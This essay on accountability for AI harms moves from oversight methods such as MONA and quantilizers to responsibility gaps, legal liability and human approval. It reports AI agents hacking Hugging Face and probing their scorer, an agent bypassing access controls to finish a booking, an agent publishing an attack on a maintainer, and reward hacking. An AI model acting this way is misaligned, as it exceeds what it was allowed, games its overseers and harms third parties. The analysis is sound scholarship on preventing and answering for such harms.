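MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, keeps an evaluator but limits how far ahead the system can plan to exploit it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step earns credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, a step earns only

immediate reward + overseer's approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The foresight therefore comes from the overseer.

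Suppose the agency's system writes to claimants in July, when many are away, and in September counts the held payments that nobody claimed back. Ordinary training credits the July letters with the unclaimed money, so the system learns to send them. Under MONA, the letters earn approval only if the overseer thinks in July that they are a good idea. If a plan needs several steps that puzzle the overseer before it produces a gain, training does not reinforce those steps.

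The system can still learn to make a single step look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they consider reward hacking within one step easier to deal with than a strategy spread over many steps. The overseer's approval is still a proxy, and a poor overseer will approve bad steps.

### Asking along the way

All these methods assume that people fix the objective, or at least the way they judge plans, in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective while the system is running. The designer can comment on what the system does, the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can pick up clues about people's wishes from its surroundings.

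In their toy case, the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33 if the system finds out which of the million lists of outcomes it faces before it asks. Asking "is this outcome safe?" about 69 outcomes on that list would give an even chance of finding a safe one.

That calculation assumes that people answer correctly and before anything goes wrong. If the agency learns about evictions after they have happened, its correction protects only next month's claimants. A system whose score depends on people's answers may also gain by influencing those answers. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when continual updating prevents catastrophe to future work. Designers can also penalise effects that would be hard to undo.

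### What restraint gives up

A rule that cannot distinguish bad unusual plans from good ones restrains both. If strong human players would choose a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 only once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 based on human play could choose it at most once in 100. Pessimistic scoring and an overseer under MONA would both probably mark the move down. A system that asks people about each surprising plan will lose good plans whose merits those people cannot see. Marklund and colleagues call reducing the risk without this loss of capability an important open problem.

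The agency can at least work out when the loss is worth accepting. If there are no freak plans, using the quantilizer to draw from the top 1% instead of taking the best of a million lowers the expected value from 3.4 to 1.9. If one plan in 100,000 is a freak, using the quantilizer raises the expected value from −10 to 1.9. On those figures, the quantilizer is the better choice if the agency believes there is more than about a 12% chance that such plans exist.

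## Can anyone deserve blame for a plan that no person chose?

Restraint makes a harmful plan less likely but does not rule it out. On the earlier figures, an agency using a quantilizer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a harmful schedule each month. Suppose it draws one in March. The schedule holds the payments of 300 people who are too ill to claim them back, and some of them lose their homes. Almost everyone would blame a caseworker who had picked out those 300 people because they were ill, but no caseworker picked them.

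### The argument for a gap

The case for a responsibility gap rests on three premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a machine makes the choice, no person has enough control or foresight.
3. A machine cannot deserve blame.

If all three are true, nobody deserves blame for the evictions, even though a person who made the same choice would.

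The term goes back to Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which considers how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do. An operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. This arrangement fails for a machine that learns, because nobody can specify in advance what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait.

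Matthias also discusses machines that search, such as genetic algorithms, in which the designer defines what a solution looks like and the program varies, recombines and selects candidates over many rounds. In genetic programming, the candidates are themselves programs, so the designer has even less control over the result. Matthias does not think statistics settle who is responsible. If 97% of lifts run close to their best, that does not rule out a particular error. The quantilizer's 1 in 1,000 is the same kind of figure.

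Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, defends the third premise. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and he considers whether to blame its programmers, the commander, or the aircraft itself. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they no longer control a system that learns, much as parents do not control their grown children. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The aircraft did choose it, but Sparrow argues that people can hold something morally responsible only if they can imagine punishing it. For that, it must be able to suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.

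In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher introduced the term "retribution gap" for a problem in criminal punishment, where people want to punish a wrongdoer but there is nobody they can fairly punish. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, cite his observation that this may encourage people to look for scapegoats. At the agency, the most likely scapegoat would be whoever pressed the button in March.

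### What the staff could foresee

The agency's staff controlled the permitted actions, the objective and the size of the search, but deliberately left the selection of the schedule to the machine.

Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm depends on how specifically it is described. Nobody could have foreseen that the March schedule would hold the payments of these 300 people, though anybody could have foreseen that something might go wrong. Blame usually depends on whether people could have foreseen the harm under a description in between, such as "sooner or later the system will hold money from people who are too ill to claim it back".

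A wide search can make that kind of harm easier to foresee. In the earlier example, a freak plan almost always wins a search over a million plans. Staff who knew this could be almost certain that a freak plan would win, even though they could not predict which one. Staff who did not know it have an excuse only if they could not reasonably have found out, and checking a few months' winning schedules would probably have shown them.

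Sparrow's argument also fits the agency less well than it fits his aircraft. He thinks a machine's choice relieves people of responsibility only if the machine acts on ends that are in some sense its own. If it is merely unpredictable, it may be similar enough to long-range artillery, where the commander accepts the risk that shells will land off target and remains responsible if they do. A system that ranks schedules by an objective the agency wrote seems closer to artillery. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are harder to classify because they sought information about the scorer. OpenAI had not asked them to do this, although OpenAI's training may have encouraged it.

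### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for at least four different problems.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, based on intention, knowledge or control | Every official has a good excuse for the evictions |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A caseworker cannot tell a claimant why her payment stopped |
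| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to a public forum | A contractor who fitted the forecasting model has the real discretion, and parliament questions only the minister |
| Active responsibility | People who see, and act on, their duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals | The engineers care only about the accuracy of the forecasts |

Closing one gap in responsibility can leave another open. If the contractor builds a tool that identifies exactly which features of a schedule raised its score, the caseworker can answer the claimant. But the same explanation may show that nobody could reasonably have expected the result, which gives every official a better excuse. If the minister promises to resign after any serious failure, parliament has someone to remove, but she may know no more than the claimant about why the payment stopped. If engineers, managers and caseworkers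 all do their duty, they close the gap in active responsibility and make harm rarer, but nobody is to blame for any harm that still occurs.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the culpability gap matters partly because people who expect to have a good excuse have less incentive to prevent harm, and because victims may be less likely to receive compensation. They criticise both those who see only the problem of blame and those who expect better explanations or new liability rules to solve everything. They recommend designing the whole system of people, institutions and machines so that it follows the relevant human reasons and fits human capacities.

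### Looking for someone to blame

One reply to the argument is to blame people for an earlier decision. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but we blame the driver for deciding to drink. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) call this the tracing-back strategy. Similarly, one could blame the agency's managers for letting a machine choose among a million schedules when they could not predict its choice.

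Tracing blame to an earlier fault works well if the managers used an untested model, since they had then done something wrong before March. It works less well if they tested the model, restrained the search, checked the winning plans and had good reason to accept a 1 in 1,000 risk, because tracing needs an earlier fault to connect the harm to. Munch and colleagues also object that if tracing always worked, it would be puzzling that so many people believe in responsibility gaps. This is weak evidence, because many people could be wrong.

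Other philosophers accept that the managers may be blameless but deny that this leaves a gap. Medicine has familiar cases of harm without fault, such as a rare side effect of a drug that the doctor was right to prescribe. Munch and colleagues report that, for Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, either someone is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) report in *The Accountability Horizon* that Königs doubts that gaps are a real problem, and that Tigard emphasises a forward-looking responsibility to correct what went wrong.

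Responsibility gaps might be rare under a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, another sceptic. As Munch and colleagues quote it, a gap requires an agent that can act but cannot be responsible, no one else who is fully responsible, and an action for which a normal human would have been responsible. The last condition depends on what the imagined human knows. A caseworker who picked out 300 people knowing they were ill would be to blame. But the agency's forecasting model may contain nothing about illness, only patterns in unclaimed payments. A caseworker who saw only those patterns might also have an excuse, and the result would then be an accident rather than a gap.

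The Hugging Face intrusion meets the last condition more clearly, because many of the agents wrote that the attack was unethical, and a person who joined it knowing this would be to blame. But it is less clear in this case that no one else was fully responsible, since OpenAI had reduced its safeguards and missed warning signs. For a clear gap in responsibility, the machine must act with what would count as guilty knowledge in a person, and the people who deployed it must have taken all reasonable care. Few documented cases seem to meet both requirements.

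The agency itself could also be to blame, even if no member of staff is. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organised groups can be agents in their own right. An organisation can gather information, weigh reasons and change its decisions, and it can know things that no single member knows. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, for instance, people at OpenAI each had different parts of the warning, so the company as a whole had the warning even though each person may have had an excuse.

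Critics reply that organisations are part of the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies created culpability gaps long before learning machines did, because so many people contribute to each decision. Himmelreich counts both groups and computer programs among the agents that cannot be responsible. If blame requires a capacity to suffer, as Sparrow argues, it is hard to see how an agency could deserve any. Anyone who blames the agency but not its software needs another way to distinguish them, perhaps the agency's ability to understand criticism and reform itself.

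Perhaps someone could agree to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever autonomous robots do. The agency could make this a condition of being its director. The objection is that blame depends on fault. If the director did nothing wrong, her promise to accept blame does not make her blameworthy, and if she did something wrong, she was blameworthy without the promise.

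A more modest version avoids this objection. The director could promise to answer for the harm instead of accepting blame for it. She would then have to explain what happened, apologise, find out how the claimants were doing and prevent it from happening again. People can take on such duties by promising, whether or not they are at fault, and she could make the promise before or after the harm occurred. The promise would mean little from someone who had no part in building or using the system. If the promise were optional, the claimants would depend on someone volunteering, which is a reason to make it part of the job.

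### Is it good to spare people blame?

Munch and colleagues argue that a responsibility gap has some value. In their example, a government must choose between human decision-makers and an AI system to decide who receives financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, including wrongly refusing some people money. If humans decide, some of them would also be responsible for wronging people, which Munch and colleagues think is bad for the wrongdoers, partly because it brings sanctions and guilt.

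They also think being responsible for wrongdoing is bad in itself. Suppose your daughter Anna and another girl, Dora, are in hospital with the same injuries after a fight. One attacked the other, who defended herself. The video footage is damaged and neither girl remembers anything, so nobody will ever know who started it. You would still hope, for Anna's sake, that it was not her. If that hope makes sense, being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person even when it has no consequences, and the government has a reason to prefer the machine.

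Danaher had argued that responsibility gaps can be welcome when every available choice is tragic, because they spare people a psychological burden. Munch and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary decisions. They claim only that this is one reason among others, and accept that people should perhaps avoid such gaps in most real cases.

The argument assumes that both options result in the same mistakes. If fear of blame makes people more careful, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest, removing it could lead to more mistakes, which would harm claimants while sparing officials from blame. The same reasoning would also support dividing a decision among so many officials that none of them was to blame, which few people would consider an improvement.

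### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove that responsibility gaps are unavoidable under certain conditions. Their preprint describes people and AI agents as a network whose members influence one another, and asks whether anyone could fairly divide the responsibility for an outcome among the members. It sets four axioms for a fair division:

- Attributability: a member gets a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
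- Foreseeability: no member's share exceeds the probability that it could have assigned to the outcome, given what it did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches some minimum size.
- Completeness: the shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem applies only if the network contains a loop of influence that includes both people and machines. For example, a system might adjust its advice in response to a doctor's decisions while the doctor adjusts those decisions in response to the advice.

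The machines must also be autonomous enough. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two measures, each between 0 and 1: how often a machine acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let L be the lowest such product among the machines in the loop, and k the number of members in the smallest loop. They argue that for some outcomes of the loop, no member's foresight can exceed 1 − L. The k shares then add up to at most

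k × (1 − L)

Completeness requires a total of 1, so a fair division is impossible if

L > 1 − 1/k

The threshold for L is 0.5 for a loop of two, 0.667 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. In an invented example with traders and trading agents, which form a loop of three, L is 0.621. The shares can therefore add up to 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If L rises to 0.7, they can add up to only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

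The agency's system probably has no such loop within a month. The staff set it up, it picks a schedule, and the letters go out. It would have such a loop if it revised the schedule daily in response to what caseworkers did.

The proof doesn't use non-vacuity. Tibebu and Shemtaga emphasise completeness, and if a division has to cover only half the responsibility, the threshold for a loop of three rises from 0.667 to 0.833. But the foreseeability axiom contributes at least as much to the conflict, because it uses a probability to limit a share of responsibility. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone and pulls the trigger. He foresees a death with a probability of one in six, so his share can be at most a sixth. If the gun fires and nobody else contributed, five-sixths of the responsibility is unassigned. The axioms conflict even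 though there is no machine and no loop, and nearly everyone would hold the man fully to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a fair division always exists below the threshold, but their proof assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, and here it is only a sixth.

The limit of 1 − L on foresight is doubtful too. If an outcome happens 95% of the time, people can expect it with about 95% confidence without predicting any of the machine's individual actions. The agency's staff would be in a similar position if they knew some freak plan was almost certain to win.

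Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated networks, and the results agreed with the theorem. They say this checks whether the model is internally consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

A division of responsibility may satisfy the axioms and still give people little of it. In the medical example, a loop contains one physician and two AI systems, and L is only 0.175. If each of the three could foresee an outcome with a probability of a half, an equal division would satisfy the first, second and fourth axioms, and also the third if the minimum share is no more than a third. But it would assign two-thirds of the responsibility to the AI systems, which on Sparrow's view cannot bear any.

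The theorem covers only the shares of responsibility given to individual members. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, although the limits on individual foresight would presumably have to change too. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of members instead. Whether that closes the gap depends on whether a group can deserve blame, which the theorem does not settle.

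### Duties that do not depend on blame

Even if the gap is real and nobody deserves blame for what happened to the 300 claimants, the agency can still owe them an explanation. It may not be able to account for every detail of the March schedule, but it can tell them that the objective counted recovered money and left out hardship.

Compensation does not require a culprit either. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already shares the cost through taxes and insurance. There is also a case for making the agency pay, since it ran the search for its own purposes and the claimants did not choose the risk. Liability law determines whether a court could order it to pay, and whether the minister should resign is a question of political responsibility.

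The agency could return the held payments, cover the cost of new housing and change the objective before the April search without first deciding whether any official was at fault. Some claimants may also want to hear that a particular person wronged them, but if the gap is real, nobody can truthfully tell them that.

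## Who can be made to answer in law when an AI agent does harm?

If the 300 claimants whose payments the agency held in March sue, they will need a defendant who can pay and a legal rule that makes that defendant liable. They don't have to establish whether anyone deserves blame. Some of those rules require fault, but in law fault can mean no more than taking less care than a reasonable person would.

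### The software is not a defendant

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's discount for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* reports that Air Canada argued the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". In its 2024 decision, the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate.

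A small claims decision binds no other court, but American law takes a similar approach. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, according to the US law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, so an AI agent is not one. Under a uniform act that nearly every state has adopted, software can bind its user to a contract even if no human read it.

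This rules out the software as a defendant but leaves open which of the people or companies behind it should answer for the harm. One company may have trained the model, another may have built it into a product, and a third may have given it passwords and a task. Even when the defendant is obvious, there may be no lawsuit. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, and the city never had to answer for it in court, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

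### Which claims need fault

| Route | Is fault necessary? | Main difficulty when an agent did the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, a lack of reasonable care | Foreseeability, and whose carelessness caused the harm |
| Product liability | No, but the product must be defective | Whether software is a product, and what the defect was |
| Strict liability | No | Few such rules clearly cover AI agents |
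| Criminal law | Usually, in the form of a guilty state of mind | No person intended or knew of the act |

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the defendant had a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports these elements from a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus. The harm only has to be of a general kind that the defendant could have foreseen. For instance, a bank that sets up a trading agent can foresee losses without foreseeing the glitch that causes them.

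A discussion paper from Singapore tests this rule with an invented case, which The Business Times retells. A personal assistant agent has to sign its user up for a class at midnight, but the server holding her data is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the server and leaks other people's information. It writes in its reasoning log that it would normally have asked her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

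Foreseeability, like blame, depends on how the event is described. A cyberattack is an unlikely result of booking a class, but an agent getting round an access control to finish a task is much less surprising, especially to a company that had read about the Hugging Face intrusion before deploying the agent. Each public incident makes it harder for later defendants to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

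Causation may be harder to prove. The harm could stem from the user's instruction, a gap in the deploying company's safety rules, or the model's training, and the companies usually hold the records that would show which. The agency's claimants could test causation more easily than most if the agency kept its million schedules. An expert could correct the objective, rescore every schedule, and check whether the March schedule was still in the top 1% from which the system drew. Nobody can rerun a month of an agent's actions on other people's systems in this way. A House bill described by Rep. Ted Lieu's office would require companies to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry.

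Older cases about software offer limited help. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case, a trading algorithm had executed cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate, and the court looked at what the programmer had intended. The Business Times notes that this approach worked because the algorithm always did exactly what its code specified. But the programmer of a system that searches a million plans may have had no intention about which plan it would choose.

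### Defective products and caged tigers

Product liability depends on the condition of the product rather than the maker's carelessness. American law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against Character Technologies, an AI chatbot company. That year, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin also proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (Sen. Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Something like fault can still matter in product liability cases, because many American courts ask whether the maker could have used a safer design at reasonable cost.

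The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. Courts may order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

The directive would still be of little use in the cases discussed so far. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial loss. The agency's claimants could not use it to recover their rent money, though they might be able to claim for a medically recognised psychological illness caused by the eviction. Hugging Face could not use it because it is a company. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on fault. The European Commission abandoned it in 2025 because it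 saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's law still governs those claims.

Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't need to show a defect. At common law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for injuries it causes, however secure the cage was. Jack Nelson, a security officer and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the companies behind AI agents to tiger owners in the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* But he holds the owner responsible for not locking the cage, which is a negligence standard.

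The Business Times objects that strict liability removes the incentive to test, because the careful company and the careless one pay the same amount after an accident. But the careful company has fewer accidents. If $1 million of testing cuts the chance of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%, the company's expected payout falls from $5 million to $1 million, so the testing is worth the money. The objection is stronger for a company that couldn't pay. A start-up with only $2 million can lose no more than that, so the same $1 million of testing reduces its expected loss by only $80,000, from $100,000 to $20,000.

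### Hacking that nobody intended

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that although an AI agent "may intentionally be doing something", it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company behind it. But another former prosecutor, Michael Zweiback, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that had tested its agents recklessly.

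The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who created such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". The companies say their known intrusions were unintended results of testing, and if so, none would meet that standard. The FBI has not announced any investigation.

Hawley has opened a separate congressional investigation, and Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue agents that Hawley chaired the same day. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that agents do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, and he asked for more public reporting of incidents. The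 hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Dickinson Wright describes two suits that plaintiffs have brought against OpenAI without waiting for Congress to act. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing under California's computer access and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general is suing both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party.

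### A new crime, and the small print

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Congress had not passed it when Dickinson Wright's article appeared on 9 November. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its terms:

- Operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
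- Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group from committing, conspiring to commit or attempting a hacking offence.

"Had reason to know" is a low standard for a crime. It covers a developer who never realised what an agent could do but should have, which is closer to negligence than to intent. The wording on operators is also awkward, because MeriTalk's summary describes the agent as reckless, and software has no state of mind for a court to examine. Hawley's earlier account, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is clearer, because there users would be liable if they deployed agents "in a reckless way".

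If an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face happened again under this law, the developer could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was testing them for that ability. The case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. In the July intrusion, OpenAI had reduced its safeguards and missed several warnings, but prosecutors could not apply the new offence to it because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help people harmed by a benefits schedule.

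Companies are also trying to shift liability by contract. Dickinson Wright quotes the updated commercial terms of one large AI provider, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Such a term binds only those who agreed to it, so if the agency had accepted one from the supplier of its forecasting model, the claimants could still sue both. But if they won against the agency, the agency might be unable to recover the money from the supplier, even if the supplier's model caused the harm.

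The supplier would then have less reason to look for the flaw. Rane had this worry about the parties best able to foresee harm. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill (*S. 2937*), has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability and a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

### Insurance, animals and legal persons

The class-booking case comes from a working group that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority convened in 2026. The group had more than 20 members from the legal community, according to Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Discussion Paper on Allocation of Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*. In its paper, IMDA (2026), the group asks who should bear the loss when an agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards. It leaves the question open and makes no specific policy recommendations, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on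 legal responsibility for AI agents* notes.

Compulsory insurance is one possible answer, and it would also deal with the start-up that cannot pay. The panel Keith reports on discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear power in the United States. Under the Act, every reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund up to a cap.

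Insurance preserves the incentive to test only if careful companies pay lower premiums, but experts on the panel thought the risks would be hard to price because the technology changes quickly. They also pointed out that different companies' systems may share weaknesses. A single flaw could then produce thousands of claims at once, whereas insurers normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year.

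Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have drawn on medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. Their scheme calls low-risk systems with an owner, such as the MyCity chatbot, Pomeranians, and dangerous ones with an owner pit bulls, which need closer regulation. Ownerless systems are foxes if the risk is low and wolves if it is high. The researchers want regulation to keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner, permissions and capabilities.

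Losing control of an agent doesn't by itself leave victims with no one to sue. Harvard Magazine offers the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario, but those agents had an identifiable, wealthy owner, so in the scheme's own terms they were escaped pit bulls.

Weinstock suggests that autonomous agents that nobody can trace to a human could be liable in the way a corporation is, perhaps with industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds. A company is already a legal person that isn't human, but it has property that a court can seize and directors whom it can summon, and an untraceable agent may have neither. A judgment against the agent would be worth only as much as the money someone had set aside, and that fund would compensate the victim whether or not the agent was a legal person.

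Legal personhood for AI agents could make victims worse off, because it could shield the agents' owners from liability, as corporate law shields owners from some of a company's debts. Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity to avoid paying. If the tribunal had agreed, Moffatt would have had a claim against a chatbot with no money.

### When nobody can find the owner

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After the project rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system that people can install on their own computers. It used a human-seeming identity on the code-hosting site GitHub, on a blog and on the social network X. For more than a week, nobody could identify its operator. Shambaugh estimated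 that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its blog.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use the incident to illustrate "constitutive AI unaccountability". They use the term for arrangements of people, software and institutions in which no one can fill the role of the actor who must answer, so accountability is impossible "regardless of effort". They identified 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 technical, seven legal and seven concerned with AI's social side). The conditions include work divided among many contributors, unclear rules, and an actor that cannot be punished. They found 17 of the 20 in the OpenClaw case, using the project's documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis.

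The count is a poor guide to how hard it was to hold someone to account, because several of the conditions, such as lacking legal personhood or being unable to learn from punishment, apply to practically any current AI system. Air Canada's chatbot met those conditions too, but Moffatt still got his money because the airline was there to pay. Shambaugh's decisive problem was that he did not know who was running the agent.

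A law could change that. It could require everyone who runs an agent on a public platform to register, and require platforms to block unregistered agents. The agent would be just as opaque and impossible to jail, but Shambaugh could have learned on the first day whom to contact or sue. Nguyen and colleagues would call this a different configuration. They claim only that no effort can succeed while a configuration persists, and they accept that new rules can change many configurations. But passing a law is also an effort, so "regardless of effort" does not cover the efforts most likely to work.

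The claim is more convincing in a narrower form. No reform could make present-day software experience punishment, so making the agent itself answer would be pointless. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that in such cases governments can only restrict the use of these systems or move accountability elsewhere, for example by making people liable regardless of fault. They also observe that the obstacles don't affect every forum equally. Because there was no known operator to take to court, the open-source community became the forum that judged the attack.

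Current American proposals would not make registration compulsory. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), a House bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents. He formally introduced his AI AGENT Act in July, on the day that OpenAI acknowledged its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A registry of trusted agents would not have identified who operated the agents in that attack.

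Even a compulsory register would miss some operators. OpenClaw has no central off switch, and an operator determined to hide could pass the agent off as a person or run it from another country. Registration would therefore work better against careless operators than malicious ones. Identifying the operator would also not be enough to establish liability. If Shambaugh sued for defamation in an American court, he would normally have to show that the operator was at least negligent, and the operator might reply that the agent wrote and published the attack before any human had read it.

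## Does a human who approves the plan make the choice accountable?

Many organisations require a person to approve an AI system's important actions in advance, so that nobody can later use the excuse that no human saw them. Suppose the benefits agency does this after the March evictions. Its system still selects one schedule from a million, but no letter goes out until an official signs off. A court or parliamentary committee could then question that official, but she could give a useful answer only if she had understood the schedule and been free to reject it.

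### What approval would have to include

The official would need to know what the schedule does, whom it affects, and what the agency could do instead. If she sees only one schedule, she can judge whether it is tolerable, but not whether a better one exists. She would also need the time to read the schedule, the competence to recognise a bad one, and the power to refuse it.

Formal power to refuse is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people should be able to override the system without harming their careers. If the agency's managers rank officials by how many schedules they send out on time, an official who refuses one damages her prospects.

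Knowledge is probably the hardest condition to meet. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that someone who acts on a system's recommendation is responsible for the decision only if she has access to an explanation of the recommendation. Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager whose system ranks an applicant last, perhaps because she is a Black woman. If Herbert cannot find out why, he may be responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against her.

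An official who signed the March schedule without knowing why it held those 300 people's payments would be in a similar position. She would be responsible for approving the schedule, but perhaps not for withholding money from people too ill to claim it, so her signature would not close the responsibility gap.

### Reading the top hundred plans

Suppose the official wants to see the alternatives and reads the 100 highest-scoring schedules, at five minutes each. This takes her eight hours and twenty minutes, and she sees one schedule in 10,000. Reading all million would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly fifty working years. For a schedule like March's, five minutes allows her only one second for each of the 300 people whose payments it holds.

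The same score picked both the winner and her hundred plans, so they are likely to share its faults. Under the agency's original forecasting model, most of the top hundred would probably hold back payments to people who rarely answer their post, and none would look unusual beside the others. A schedule that recovered slightly less money and left those people alone might rank 40,000th.

Reading from the top does help catch freak plans, because they outrank everything else. In the earlier example, a million plans contain about ten of them. Suppose the official has a 90% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others, and approves the first schedule that looks acceptable. She rejects all ten only 35% of the time. If the system had searched only a thousand plans, a freak plan would have had a 1% chance of winning, and her review would have cut that to 0.1%. Approval works much better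 when the agency has already limited the search.

### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

A 90% success rate may be optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

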